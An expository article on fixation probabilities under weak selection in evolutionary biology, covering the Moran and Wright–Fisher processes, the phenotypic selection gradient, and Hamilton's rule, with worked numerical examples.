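# Fixation Probability under Weak Selection and the Phenotypic Selection Gradient

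## Fixation, random drift and weak selection

An inherited variant reaches fixation when every member of the population carries it. The fixation probability of a new mutant, written ρ, is the chance that the descendants of a single mutant eventually make up the entire population. Biologists use ρ to judge mutants because a mutant's fate depends on chance as well as natural selection. The carrier of a useful variant may die before it reproduces, and a harmful variant may spread by luck. Biologists call these chance changes in the numbers of each type random drift. Drift matters most while a type is rare, as every new mutant is.

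Fixation probabilities are also used to build theories of longer-term evolution. McCandlish, Epstein and Plotkin (2013) write in *Formal properties of the probability of fixation* that the most common way to do this is to assume that mutations are so rare that each new one is lost or fixed before the next arises. The whole course of evolution then depends on which mutants fix and how often.

Theorists can calculate the fixation probability ρ exactly only for a few simple models. They therefore often study weak selection, in which a mutant and the residents (the type that fills the population when the mutant appears) reproduce almost equally well, and ask whether a small difference between the two types raises or lowers ρ. If the mutant's trait differs slightly from the residents', they can answer this with a phenotypic selection gradient, which they compute from the fitness of individuals.

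### Why one type must take over

Consider a population of constant size N, made up of haploid individuals that each carry one gene copy. Some are mutants and the rest are residents. Offspring inherit their parent's type, and no further mutation occurs. The all-mutant and all-resident states are permanent because neither can produce the missing type. A mixed population eventually reaches one of these states with probability 1. From any mixture, some sequence of births and deaths, perhaps a very unlikely one, leaves only one type alive. If the probability of such a sequence within any N steps is at least q > 0, then the probability that both types remain after kN steps is at most (1 − q)^k, which approaches zero as k grows.

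Moran and Watterson (1959), in *The Genetic Effects of Family Structure in Natural Populations*, stated in genetic terms that every finite interbreeding population without mutation eventually becomes homozygous, with only one version of the gene remaining. McAvoy and Allen (2019), in *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection*, give a condition that covers far more models, namely that at least one individual must be able to found a lineage that takes over the population. However, Traulsen and Hauert (2009), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, point out that the average time to fixation grows exponentially with population size where selection favours a mixture of the two types.

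Now suppose that mutants and residents have equal fitness, the neutral case. Far enough in the future, every member of the population will descend from just one of the N individuals alive today. In an unstructured population, each of the N is equally likely to be that ancestor, so a single neutral mutant has fixation probability 1/N, and a group of i neutral mutants has fixation probability i/N. In a structured population, such as a network in which some members have many neighbours and others few, the N individuals' chances of being that ancestor still add up to one but need not be equal.

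### The Moran and Wright–Fisher processes

Each step of the Moran process consists of one birth and one death. Suppose a population of N individuals contains i mutants, each with relative fitness r, meaning that it is r times as likely to reproduce as a resident. The parent is a mutant with probability ir/(ir + N − i), and its offspring replaces an individual drawn at random. The number of mutants rises by one when a mutant gives birth and a resident dies, falls by one when a resident gives birth and a mutant dies, and otherwise stays the same. With three neutral mutants (r = 1) in a population of ten, the chance of a rise is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, the chance of a fall is also 0.21, and the chance of no change is 0.58.

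In the Wright–Fisher process, each new generation replaces the whole population. The N parents produce a large pool of offspring, each parent contributing in proportion to its fitness, and N random draws from the pool form the next generation. If i of the parents are mutants with relative fitness 1 + s, each draw yields a mutant with probability i(1 + s)/(i(1 + s) + N − i). The number of mutants in the next generation therefore follows a binomial distribution, and in a single generation it can go from any value between 1 and N − 1 to any value from 0 to N.

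In *Bridging Wright-Fisher and Moran models*, Alexandre, Abbara and colleagues (2024) connected the two processes with a model in which M of the N individuals are replaced at each step. M = 1 gives the Moran process and M = N gives Wright–Fisher. For a mutant with a small advantage s in a population large enough that Ns is well above 1, they found a fixation probability of about 2s/(2 − c), where c = M/N. This is about s in the Moran process and 2s in Wright–Fisher. Selection has the same effect per generation in both, but drift is twice as strong in the Moran process because the variance in offspring number is twice as large.

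### The exact Moran result

The Moran process has an exact solution because the number of mutants changes by at most one at each step. Traulsen and Hauert derive it as follows. Let γ(i) be the chance of a fall divided by the chance of a rise when there are i mutants. The probability of eventual takeover from i mutants must equal the average of the takeover probabilities from the states that the next step can reach. Rearranging this condition shows that adding one more mutant at i raises the takeover probability by γ(i) times as much as adding the previous one did. All these increments together must add up to one, because the takeover probability is 0 with no mutants and 1 with N. Solving for the first increment gives the fixation probability of a single mutant:

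ρ = 1 / (1 + γ(1) + γ(1)γ(2) + … + γ(1)γ(2)⋯γ(N − 1))

If the chances of a rise and a fall are equal at every i, each γ is 1 and ρ is 1/N, in agreement with the argument from ancestry. If the mutant has a constant relative fitness r, each γ is 1/r. The denominator is then a geometric series, and the formula shortens to

ρ = (1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/r^N).

With N = 100 and r = 1.01, a mutant that reproduces 1% faster than the residents fixes with probability of about 0.0157, more than 50% above the neutral value of 0.01, but it still dies out more than 98% of the time. A mutant with r = 0.99 fixes with probability of about 0.0058, which is still more than half the neutral value. Selection has a much stronger effect when N is 1,000. The mutant with the 1% advantage then fixes with probability of about 0.0099, roughly ten times the neutral value of 0.001, while the one with the 1% disadvantage fixes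 with probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁷. Even in an infinitely large population, the favoured mutant fixes with probability of only 1 − 1/r, or about 1%.

A mutant can reproduce at the same rate as residents and still have a fixation probability above the neutral value of 1/N. Pecho, Tkadlec and Nowak (2026), in *The evolutionary advantage of replacers in the Moran process*, studied mutants whose offspring always replace a resident and never another mutant. A single such mutant fixes with probability of about √(2/(πN)), which is 0.08 for N = 100, compared with 0.01 for a neutral mutant. Every mutant birth increases the number of mutants, so once there are at least two, their number is more likely to rise than fall.

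The slope of ρ at r = 1 measures how strongly a tiny advantage moves a mutant away from neutrality. It follows from the geometric series, whose terms are 1, 1/r, 1/r² and so on up to 1/r^(N−1). At r = 1 the term 1/r^k falls at rate k as r increases, so the whole denominator falls at rate 1 + 2 + … + (N − 1) = N(N − 1)/2. Since ρ is one over that denominator, its slope is N(N − 1)/2 multiplied by ρ², which is 1/N² at neutrality. The result is

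slope of ρ at r = 1: (N − 1)/(2N).

For N = 100 the slope is 0.495, so an advantage of 0.1% adds about 0.0005 to the neutral probability of 0.01, a proportional gain of 5%. McCandlish and colleagues prefer to measure the effect in proportional terms. The proportional slope is (N − 1)/2, so a given advantage has a larger proportional effect in a larger population. The slope also depends on the order of birth and death. If one individual first dies at random and the survivors then compete to fill the gap, the slope is (N − 2)/(2N), as *Transient amplifiers of selection and reducers of fixation for death-Birth updating* reports. Selection is slightly weaker in this case because the dead individual does not compete.

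Kimura (1962), in *On the probability of fixation of mutant genes in a population*, credits R. A. Fisher with the first quantitative treatment of fixation probability, in 1922. J. B. S. Haldane found in 1927 that an advantageous gene in a very large population survives with a probability of about 2s, and Fisher in 1930 and Sewall Wright in 1931 obtained equivalent results. All of them reasoned that copies of a rare mutant hardly interfere with one another, so each founds a separate family and the mutant survives unless every family dies out. In 1958 Moran modified Wright's model so that births and deaths occur one at a time, and obtained exact solutions. Kimura treated a gene's frequency as diffusing continuously, and derived a general formula for ρ from the mean and variance of the change in frequency per generation. His formula includes Haldane's 2s as a special case and gives 1/(2N) for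 a neutral gene in a diploid population, where N individuals carry 2N copies. According to McCandlish and Stoltzfus (2014), in *Modeling evolution using the probability of fixation*, biologists began only in 1969 to calculate rates of evolution by multiplying the rate at which mutations arise by their probability of fixation.

Kimura's approximation is still used regularly, partly because the Wright–Fisher process has no short formula for fixation probability like the one for the Moran process. For a single mutant with s = 0.01 in a haploid Wright–Fisher population of N = 100, the approximation gives a fixation probability of about 0.023.

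### When fitness depends on others

The short formula needs an r that stays the same from the first mutant copy to the last, and social behaviour breaks this condition. Consider a game between two players, each of whom either cooperates or defects. Two cooperators receive R each, and two defectors receive P each. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator receives S and the defector T. The letters come from the prisoner's dilemma (reward, punishment, sucker's payoff, temptation), in which T > R > P > S, but they serve equally well for any game with two strategies:

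| | against a cooperator | against a defector |
|---|---|---|
| a cooperator receives | R | S |
| a defector receives | T | P |

Let R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1, and let each of 100 individuals play against all the others. A lone cooperator earns 0 on average, while the defectors earn 1.04. A lone defector earns 5, while the cooperators earn 2.97. No single r describes both situations. If instead R > T and P > S, as when people must all drive on the same side of the road, a strategy does badly while it is rare and well once it is common, so the direction of selection reverses on the way to fixation.

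In a well-mixed population that changes by one individual at a time, the sum with the γ terms still gives ρ, but each γ now has a different value and the sum seldom simplifies to an interpretable form. Two strategies in an infinite population have three generic selection scenarios, whereas *Evolutionary game dynamics in finite populations* (2004) lists eight for finite populations, and the same four payoffs can fall under different scenarios at different population sizes.

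Population structure makes fixation probabilities harder to calculate than frequency dependence does. If individuals interact only with neighbours on a network, the state of the population depends on which sites the mutants hold, not just on how many there are. Each of the N sites can hold either type, so there are 2^N possible arrangements and about as many equations to solve, or roughly 10^30 for N = 100. Symmetry reduces this number in a few cases. On a ring, the descendants of one mutant always form an unbroken stretch, so it is enough to count them. On a star, where every outer site connects only to a centre, one also needs the type of the central individual. *The Mixed Birth-death/death-Birth Moran Process* (2025) uses these simplifications to obtain exact results for both shapes. For structured populations in general, when fitness also depends on the frequency of each type, the proofs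 in *Computational complexity of ecological and evolutionary spatial dynamics* imply that no simple formula for ρ exists.

Fixation probabilities take much less computation near neutrality. When the types do not differ in fitness, who replaces whom does not depend on which individuals carry the mutation. Theorists can therefore work out lines of descent first, ignoring type, and then add the first-order effect of selection. McAvoy and Allen showed that the number of equations then grows only as N^(D+1), where D is the largest number of individuals whose types one has to consider jointly. When r is constant, D is 1, so a population of 100 requires on the order of 10,000 equations.

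### Two meanings of weak selection

*A mathematical formalism for natural selection with arbitrary spatial and genetic structure* (2018) gives a general definition of weak selection, in which the competition between two types approximates neutral drift. This can happen for two different reasons, and researchers call both cases weak selection.

Under small-trait weak selection, residents express a trait value z and mutants express z + δ, where δ is small, so the two behave almost alike. For example, suppose everyone in a village gives 20% of the harvest to neighbours and one family gives 21%. Food sharing may decide who survives the winter, but that family's prospects barely differ from everyone else's. In the game with payoffs R, S, T and P, residents might cooperate half the time and mutants 51% of the time. The review *Evolutionary game theory* (2009) calls this case δ-weak selection.

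Under small-payoff weak selection, the strategies may differ completely, but the game contributes only a small share ω to reproduction. Traulsen and Hauert write an individual's fitness in the Moran process as 1 − ω + ωπ, where π is its average payoff from the game. With ω = 0.01, a defector who earns 5 has fitness 1.04, and a cooperator who earns 0 has fitness 0.99, the baseline from everything the game does not affect. The usual justification, which *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* (2024) repeats, is that reproductive success depends on many factors, of which any one game is a small part.

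Small-payoff calculations start from the same neutral baseline as the Moran slope. *Multiplayer social dilemmas in completely mixed populations and networks of mixing communities* approximates the fixation probability of cooperation as 1/N plus ω times the slope of ρ with respect to ω, provided that ωN is also close to zero. This condition restricts the approximation in large populations, because a share ω that is negligible among 50 individuals can outweigh drift among 50,000.

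Under small-trait weak selection, the selection gradient describes mutants that resemble the residents, whereas a small-payoff analysis compares strategies that stay distinct however little the game affects fitness. A mutant favored under one kind of weak selection may therefore not be favored under the other.

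## The selection gradient as the slope of the fixation probability

Under small-trait weak selection, the fixation probability ρ of a mutant with trait z + δ depends only on the deviation δ once the residents' trait z and the population size N are given. Near δ = 0 it is close to a straight line:

ρ(δ) = 1/N + δρ′(0) + O(δ²)

The term 1/N is the fixation probability of a neutral mutant, and ρ′(0) is the slope of ρ where mutant and resident do not differ. The term O(δ²) is an error that shrinks at least as fast as δ² as δ approaches 0. If the slope is positive, a mutant with a slightly larger trait value fixes more often than a neutral one.

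François Rousset, Sylvain Billiard, Laurent Lehmann and colleagues have built a theory of social evolution on this slope. Lehmann (2012), in *The stationary distribution of a continuously varying strategy in a class-structured population*, compares this theory with classical evolutionary game theory and with adaptive dynamics, which treats long-term evolution as a succession of small mutations. Both usually leave out random drift in the population as a whole. Rousset and his colleagues include drift because they judge a mutant by its fixation probability, which depends on everything that happens to it between its appearance and its loss or fixation. Van Cleve and Akçay (2012), in *Pathways to social evolution*, add that the slope is practical, because even when ρ cannot be calculated, its first-order term is proportional to a selection gradient, which is much easier to obtain.

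The method also works at any population size, because the slope is exact at neutrality for every N. Haldane's and Kimura's approximations both assume a large population, and Lehmann and Rousset (2009) contrast them with the slope in *Perturbation expansions of multilocus fixation probabilities for frequency-dependent selection*.

The slope is easier to calculate than ρ because it requires averaging only over the neutral process. The fixation probability ρ is the mutant's starting frequency plus the expected changes in its frequency over all later generations. Selection alters both the mutant's expected gain or loss from each mixture of types and how often each mixture occurs. At neutrality the expected gain from every mixture is zero, so under weak selection it is of order δ. The change in how often a mixture occurs is also of order δ, so it affects ρ only at order δ². To first order, one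 can therefore let the population drift as if the mutant were neutral and add up the small gains that selection gives it.

Rousset and Billiard (2000) used neutral calculations of this kind for a population of groups spaced evenly along a line, whose members disperse only locally. As Taylor, Irwin and Day (2000) described the problem, a finite population is never really at equilibrium, because its present composition is just one of many that chance could have produced. Rousset and Billiard's coefficients give the change in mutant frequency averaged over all these possible compositions. The coefficients depend on the probability that two gene copies are of the same type, in a model where mutation recurs at a low rate.

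Recurrent mutation is an odd assumption here, since a fixation probability describes the fate of one mutant when no others arise. *A minimal derivation of convergence stability measures* (Rousset, 2003) removed it. Rousset considered a finite number of groups that are alike in size, selection and dispersal, and expressed the measure of selection in terms of the average coalescence time of two gene copies, which is the time since they last had a common ancestor. The algebra of recurrent mutation remains convenient for solving particular models. In an unstructured population, the argument takes only a few lines.

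### From an individual's fitness to the mutant's frequency

Wakano and Lehmann (2012), in *Evolutionary and convergence stability for continuous phenotypes in finite populations*, derive the slope of the fixation probability for an unstructured population of N haploid individuals. An individual's fitness w is the expected number of adult descendants it leaves after one life cycle, and it may depend on the traits of everyone in the population. When all individuals express the same trait value z, each has fitness 1, because the population size is constant and the individuals are interchangeable.

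Suppose one individual raises its trait by a small δ while the others stay at z. Its fitness becomes approximately 1 + δS(z), where S(z) is the derivative of an individual's fitness with respect to its own trait. This derivative is the phenotypic selection gradient for an unstructured population. The N individuals must still leave N descendants in total, so the others lose δS(z) between them and, by symmetry, δS(z)/(N − 1) each.

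If there are m mutants, their effects simply add up to first order. Each individual gains δS(z) if it is a mutant itself, and loses δS(z)/(N − 1) for every other mutant in the population:

fitness of a mutant: 1 + δS(z) − δS(z)(m − 1)/(N − 1)

fitness of a resident: 1 − δS(z)m/(N − 1)

The expected frequency of the mutant in the next generation is its present frequency, p = m/N, multiplied by the fitness of a mutant. The expected change is therefore

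δS(z)(p − p₂),

where p₂ = m(m − 1)/(N(N − 1)) is the chance that two different individuals, drawn at random, both carry the mutant. The difference p − p₂ is the chance that the first individual drawn is a mutant and the second a resident. It is zero when only one type remains, and it is largest when the two types are equally common.

Fitness must be defined here by the number of adult descendants. Lehmann and Rousset (2014), in *The genetical theory of social behaviour*, stress that descendants must be counted after a complete life cycle, including the stage at which juveniles compete for places, and that authors do not always follow this definition. An individual that produces twice as many juveniles does not have twice the fitness if some of those juveniles compete with one another. If fecundity (the number of juveniles) were used in place of fitness, the losses and gains would not cancel,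 and the derivation would fail at its first step.

### Adding up the generations

Eventually the mutant's frequency is either 1 or 0, so its expected frequency is then its fixation probability, ρ. This probability equals the starting frequency, 1/N, plus the sum of the expected changes in all later generations. Each expected change is δS(z) times the average value of p − p₂ in that generation, and to first order one can take this average from the neutral process.

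In a neutral Wright–Fisher population, the average of p stays the same. To find p₂ in the next generation, draw two individuals and ask about their parents. With probability 1/N they have the same parent, and both are mutants if that parent was one, which has probability p. Otherwise they have two different parents, who are both mutants with probability p₂. On average, then,

next p₂ = p/N + (1 − 1/N)p₂.

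Subtracting this from p shows that the average of p − p₂ shrinks by the factor 1 − 1/N in every generation. With a single mutant, p is 1/N and p₂ is zero, so the sequence starts at 1/N. Its sum over all generations is

(1/N) × [1 + (1 − 1/N) + (1 − 1/N)² + …] = (1/N) × N = 1.

The expected changes therefore add up to δS(z), which gives

ρ(δ) ≈ 1/N + δS(z), or ρ′(0) = S(z).

With N = 100, half of the total accumulates in the first 69 generations. Most mutants have disappeared by then, and the average counts them as zeros.

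This calculation differentiates an infinite sum term by term, which requires the sum of derivatives to converge uniformly for all δ near zero, meaning that convergence does not become arbitrarily slow at particular values of δ. Sabin Lessard and Véronique Ladret proved uniform convergence for a broad family of models in which all individuals are exchangeable. Lehmann and Rousset's 2009 paper extends the proof to several genes.

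The factor N that cancels 1/N in the sum is a coalescence time. Going back in time, two lines of descent in a Wright–Fisher population merge with probability 1/N per generation, so they take N generations on average to merge. Pfaffelhuber and Vogt (2012), in *Populations under frequency-dependent selection and genetic drift*, give the same proof for a very large population, with time in units of N generations. The chance that two individuals drawn at random differ in type then decays as e^(−t), because they can differ only if their lines of descent have not yet merged. The proof needs the ancestry of only two individuals when mutants deviate slightly from residents. If the mutant plays a wholly different strategy, its fitness also depends on how often mutants meet each other, and the proof needs the ancestry of three.

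Wakano and Lehmann give the slope for other unstructured life cycles as

ρ′(0) = (T₂/N)S(z),

where T₂ is the mean coalescence time of two gene copies. In the Moran process, two lines merge with probability 2/N² per step, so T₂ is N²/2 steps. Fitness per step changes much less than fitness per generation, because only one individual reproduces. If the trait is fecundity itself and residents have a fecundity of 1, S is (1/N)(1 − 1/N) per step. The product is (N − 1)/(2N), the same slope that the exact Moran formula gives at r = 1. T₂ and N are always positive, so the sign of the slope is the sign of S(z) in either process.

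### Two worked cases

Constant selection is a simple check on the Wright–Fisher result. Let residents have fecundity 1 and mutants 1 + s, so that s takes the place of δ. In this process an individual's fitness is its fecundity divided by the population's average. If one individual raises its fecundity by a small s, it also raises the average by s/N, so its fitness rises by s(1 − 1/N). The slope is therefore 1 − 1/N. Lehmann and Rousset (2009) obtain the same value by adding up the changes in frequency directly.

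This can be checked by hand for N = 2. Each of the two places in the next generation goes to a mutant with probability (1 + s)/(2 + s). The draws repeat until both places hold the same type, so the exact fixation probability is ρ = (1 + s)²/(1 + (1 + s)²). For s = 0.1 this is 0.5475, and the linear approximation gives 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.55. For N = 100 and s = 0.001, Kimura's approximation gives 0.01102 and the linear one gives 0.01099.

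The method becomes more useful when payoffs depend on what others do. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1, an individual who cooperates with probability x, among partners who cooperate with probability y, earns 1 − x + 4y − xy on average. Suppose that fecundity equals this payoff. Write f for the payoff when everyone expresses z, f₁ for the effect of an individual's own trait on its payoff, and f₂ for the effect of its partner's trait. Raising one's own trait by a small amount changes one's own payoff at rate f₁ and the population's average at rate (f₁ + f₂)/N. The gradient is

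S(z) = [f₁ − (f₁ + f₂)/N] / f.

If 100 residents each cooperate half the time, f is 2.25, f₁ is −1.5 and f₂ is 3.5, so S is about −0.68. A mutant's fixation probability is about 0.0093 if it cooperates 50.1% of the time and about 0.0107 if it cooperates 49.9% of the time.

The term (f₁ + f₂)/N, which calculations for infinite populations omit, reflects the fact that helping a partner raises the average against which the helper competes. This adds only 0.02 to a direct cost of 1.5 in a population of 100, but 0.4 in a population of 5.

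### Why the number of mutants does not matter

An obvious objection is that one number can hardly settle a mutant's fate when fitness depends on how common each type is. The two fitness expressions above answer this for small δ. Subtracting the resident's fitness from the mutant's leaves

δS(z)N/(N − 1),

and the number of mutants m has dropped out. Adding another mutant to the population does change everyone's fitness, but to first order it changes the fitness of mutants and residents by the same amount. An advantage that depended on mutants meeting mutants would require two deviations at once, one in each partner, so it would be of order δ × δ.

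A coordination game with strongly frequency-dependent payoffs illustrates the point. Two partners each choose A or B, and each earns 1 if they match and nothing otherwise. If a partner chooses A with probability y, increasing one's own probability of choosing A changes one's expected payoff at a rate of 2y − 1, which changes sign at y = 0.5. If one type always chooses A and the other always chooses B, selection reverses direction on the way to fixation. If residents instead choose A 60% of the time and mutants 61%, y stays between 0.60 and 0.61 whatever the number of mutants, so the rate stays between 0.20 and 0.22. Frequency then affects the strength of selection but not its direction.

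According to Lehmann and Rousset's 2014 review, the same property holds for large populations made up of families or groups. To first order, an individual's fitness depends only on its own trait value, the average among its neighbours and the average in the population. The resulting expression applies to common mutants as well as rare ones, so the direction of selection is constant if gene copies have additive effects on the trait. Calculating selection in such populations also requires relatedness, a measure of how much more likely neighbours are than random members of the population to carry the same gene copy.

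Champagnat and Lambert (2007), in *Adaptive dynamics in logistic branching populations*, arrive at the same conclusion in a model whose population size fluctuates. Individuals give birth at a constant rate and die through competition with others. The authors split a mutant's possible advantages into four:

- fertility, a higher birth rate;
- defence, a lower sensitivity to competition;
- aggressiveness, a stronger competitive effect on everyone else;
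- isolation, weaker competition between the two types than within them.

If mutants make up a share p of the starting population, each of the first three changes the fixation probability in proportion to p(1 − p), which is never negative. Isolation contributes in proportion to p(1 − p)(1 − 2p), which turns negative once mutants are in the majority, because isolation helps whichever type is rarer. But when the mutant's trait is close to the residents', isolation is of order δ², so Champagnat and Lambert's gradient contains only the other three terms, whose effects do not change sign with p.

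The argument fails where S(z) is zero. At such a trait value, called a singular point, terms of order δ² determine whether selection favors the mutant, and these terms can depend on frequency.

### How far the derivation extends

In a structured population, the same calculation works with a weighted mutant frequency. On a network, individuals in some places may be likelier than others to be ancestors of the future population, so the unweighted frequency of a neutral mutant can change in a predictable direction. McAvoy and Allen therefore weight each place by its reproductive value, the probability under neutrality that the whole population will eventually descend from its present occupant. Without selection, the expected change in the weighted frequency is again zero from every mixture of mutants and residents, and the neutral benchmark for a mutant in a given place is that place's reproductive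 value. They proved that, for any fixed population size and structure, ρ equals, to first order in δ, the starting weighted frequency plus δ times the sum of the first-order gains over the neutral process. Their theorem generalises Rousset's 2003 result.

The proof assumes that the probabilities of birth and death vary smoothly with δ near zero, which is not true of every model. Suppose that individuals compare two neighbours and always copy the one who earned more. The slightest difference in payoff then has the same effect as a large one, and ρ can jump as soon as δ departs from zero, in which case it has no slope there. If individuals instead copy the more successful neighbour with a probability that rises gradually with the difference in payoff, the slope exists and the theorem applies.

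Selection on other genes does not alter the slope either. In the 2009 paper, Lehmann and Rousset added a second gene with its own favourable variant and let the two genes recombine. A new mutant at the first gene may happen to arise in a carrier of that variant and spread with it, or in a non-carrier and fall behind. Averaged over where the mutant arises, these effects cancel to first order, and the slope is again 1 − 1/N per unit of the mutant's own advantage. Interference between selected genes, known as the Hill–Robertson effect, should appear only in terms of third order or higher.

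Researchers still use the same steps for new models. *Two timescales in stochastic evolutionary games* (2024) adds up successive expected changes in mutant frequency for a model in which lineages merge on two very different timescales. *Fixation probabilities for multi-allele Moran dynamics with weak selection* (2026) treats a Moran process with several types competing at once. It starts from the neutral solution, in which each type's fixation probability is its initial frequency. The first-order correction then follows from a linear equation, with the boundary condition that the correction is zero wherever a single type has taken over.

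### What a positive gradient guarantees

If S(z) > 0 and ρ has a slope at neutrality, there is a positive number δ₀ such that every mutant with a deviation between 0 and δ₀ has a fixation probability above 1/N, and every mutant with a deviation between −δ₀ and 0 has one below 1/N. This follows from the definition of a derivative. As δ approaches zero, (ρ(δ) − 1/N)/δ approaches the slope, which is positive, so the ratio is positive once δ is close enough to zero. If S(z) < 0, the conclusions for positive and negative deviations swap. If S(z) = 0, the gradient does not determine whether mutants with small deviations have fixation probabilities above or below 1/N.

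The same conclusion follows without using the slope of ρ. The mutant's fixation probability is 1/N plus the sum of its expected gains in frequency. If the mutant is fitter than the residents at every frequency, all these gains are positive, so ρ exceeds 1/N. A positive gradient ensures that the mutant is fitter at every frequency when δ is small and positive, because its first-order advantage does not depend on frequency.

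The argument from fitness at every frequency also applies to some mutants with large deviations. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a mutant that cooperates less than the residents has a higher fecundity at every frequency, no matter how much less it cooperates, so it fixes with a probability above 1/N. This conclusion requires checking the payoffs at every frequency and does not follow from S(z) alone.

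When S(z) > 0, a mutant with a slightly larger trait value is more likely to fix than a neutral one, but its fixation can still be unlikely. With N = 100, S(z) = 1 and δ = 0.001, its fixation probability is about 0.011, compared with 0.010 for a neutral mutant, so almost 99% of such mutants die out. Selection can still shape the trait if many mutants arise over a long time, because those that raise it fix slightly more often than those that lower it.

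A positive gradient also does not imply rapid fixation. A neutral mutant that takes over a large Wright–Fisher population needs about 2N generations on average, and a tiny advantage barely shortens this. The slope gives no separate information about time. Molina and Earn (2017), in *On selection in finite populations*, point out that models of drift can match the Wright–Fisher process in the mean and variance of each generation's change and still differ greatly in how long one type takes to replace the other. Selection can even prolong fixation. *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection* (2008) describes games between distinct strategies with small payoffs in which a mutant has an advantage while rare and a disadvantage once common. Mutants that fix in these games take longer than neutral ones.

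The bound δ₀ may depend on the population size. Suppose individuals can release a toxin in any amount x. A producer loses x² from a baseline fecundity of 1 and reduces the fecundity of each of the other N − 1 individuals by x/(N − 1). When nobody produces the toxin, S(0) = 1/N, which is positive for every N because the harm to competitors is proportional to x, while the producer's own loss is proportional to x². A producer's fecundity exceeds a non-producer's by x/(N − 1) − x², however many producers there are, so producing the toxin is favoured only if x is below 1/(N − 1). This limit is 0.1 in a population of 11 and 0.001 in a population of 1,001, and it approaches zero as N grows, so no single positive δ₀ works for all population sizes.

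The linear approximation is also less accurate in large populations. With constant selection, N = 1,000 and s = 0.01, it gives a fixation probability of 0.011, but Kimura's formula gives 0.020. For s = −0.01 it gives −0.009, which is impossible for a probability, although it is correctly below the neutral value. Lehmann and Rousset found in 2009 that such approximations are accurate only if Ns is at most about 1, but that they generally predict the direction of frequency-dependent selection correctly for Ns well above 1.

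For mutants that differ greatly from the residents, the sign of the gradient can wrongly predict whether selection favors fixation. Suppose that ten individuals play the coordination game in a Moran process, reproducing in proportion to their payoffs, and that residents choose A 40% of the time. Partners mostly choose B, so S(0.4) is negative, and a mutant that chooses A 41% of the time is less likely to fix than a neutral one. A mutant that always chooses A does worse than the residents when there are one or two such mutants, but better when there are three or more. Its fixation probability under the exact Moran formula is 0.14, compared with 0.10 for a neutral mutant.

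## Selection gradients for social traits among relatives and neighbours

In the prisoner's dilemma and the coordination game above, partners meet at random, so a mutant's partners are no more likely than other individuals to carry the mutation. Few real populations mix this thoroughly. Seeds fall near the parent plant, siblings share a nest, and bacteria divide beside their own copies. A mutant therefore often helps or harms other mutants, so the selection gradient needs a term for neighbours' effects on each other. The slope of the fixation probability is still a positive number times the gradient, so the gradient's sign means the same as before.

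### Costs, benefits and relatedness

Lehmann and Rousset derive the gradient for a large population divided into many groups, such as families or colonies. They write the fitness of one individual, the focal individual, as w(z_f, z_n, z_p), where z_f is its own trait value, z_n is the average among its neighbours (the other members of its group), and z_p is the average in the rest of the population. Fitness is 1 whenever everyone expresses the same trait value, so the effects of the three trait values on w add up to zero.

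Suppose that a mutation with deviation δ has frequency p in the population. Let p_f be 1 if the focal individual is a mutant and 0 if it is a resident, and let p_n be the frequency of mutants among its neighbours. To first order in δ, its fitness is

w ≈ 1 + δ(∂w/∂z_f)(p_f − p) + δ(∂w/∂z_n)(p_n − p),

where ∂w/∂z_f is the rate at which w changes when only z_f changes, starting from a population in which everyone expresses z.

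Relatedness, r, links p_n to p_f. On average,

p_n = p + r(p_f − p).

If 10% of the population are mutants and r is 1/2, a mutant's neighbours are mutants 55% of the time and a resident's neighbours 5% of the time. With this expression in place of p_n, the average fitness of a mutant exceeds that of a resident by δS(z), where

S(z) = ∂w/∂z_f + r ∂w/∂z_n.

The expected change in the mutant's frequency over one generation is δp(1 − p)S(z), so its direction is the same at every frequency.

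Now write −c for ∂w/∂z_f and b for ∂w/∂z_n. The gradient is positive when

−c + rb > 0.

This is Hamilton's rule, which W. D. Hamilton published in 1964. The cost c is the fitness an individual loses by expressing slightly more of the trait, and the benefit b is the fitness it gains when its neighbours do so. Both are marginal quantities, measured at the residents' trait value, so they can change as the trait evolves.

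The value of r is the probability that the ancestral lines of two group members' gene copies, traced back in time, meet in a common ancestor within the group before either leads to an immigrant. If they meet, both copies are mutant or neither is. Otherwise their types are independent. For groups of N adults that all die each generation, with a fraction m of the young dispersing to random groups, this gives r = (1 − m)²/[N − (N − 1)(1 − m)²]. With ten adults per group, r is about 0.30 if 10% of the young disperse and about 0.03 if half do. The argument requires dispersal to be strong compared with selection, so that p hardly changes over the few generations in which the lines could meet.

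S(z) sums the effects that a focal individual receives. The inclusive fitness effect instead sums the effects that the individual causes, each weighted by its relatedness to the recipient. The two sums agree for small mutations in a population of interchangeable individuals, because what a typical individual receives from its neighbours equals what it gives them. Scott and Wild (2023), in *How to make an inclusive-fitness model*, prefer to sum the effects an actor causes, since an animal controls whom it helps but not who helps it. They still recommend checking the resulting trait value against a model that sums effects received.

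Researchers disagree about how generally Hamilton's rule holds. In *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, van Veelen (2025) argues that there is a family of nested rules, in which more complicated rules contain the simple rules for simple fitness effects. The selection gradient gives a narrower result, for small mutations with additive effects. The simulations in *Linked selection and the evolution of altruism in family‐structured populations* support this result in a setting that its derivation leaves out, where individuals helped their full siblings while selection removed harmful mutations from nearby genes. Hamilton's rule still predicted whether selection favoured the helping variant, but selection on the nearby genes strengthened drift, which moved the variant's fixation probability closer to the neutral value.

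### Workers in a colony

Lehmann and Rousset illustrate the gradient with social insects whose queens control whether their offspring become reproductives or sterile workers. The trait z is the fraction that become workers. Without workers, a young reproductive survives with probability ε, and this probability rises in a straight line to 1 as the fraction of workers in the colony rises to 1. The surviving reproductives disperse at random over a large number of colony sites. The fitness of a gene copy in a queen is

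w = (1 − z_f)(ε + (1 − ε)z_n) / [(1 − z_p)(ε + (1 − ε)z_p)].

The numerator is the fraction of the queen's offspring that become reproductives, multiplied by their chance of survival. The denominator is the population average of the same product. Differentiating gives

S(z) = −1/(1 − z) + r(1 − ε)/(ε + (1 − ε)z).

The cost of turning more offspring into workers rises with z, because a queen with few reproductives left loses a larger share of them. The benefit falls with z, because extra workers add proportionally less to survival that is already high. For r = 1/2 and ε = 0.2, the values are:

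| fraction of workers, z | cost c | benefit b | S(z) = −c + b/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 4.00 | +1.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 2.86 | +0.32 |
| 1/6 | 1.20 | 2.40 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1.43 | 1.82 | −0.52 |

Selection favours slightly more workers when z is below 1/6 and slightly fewer when it is above.

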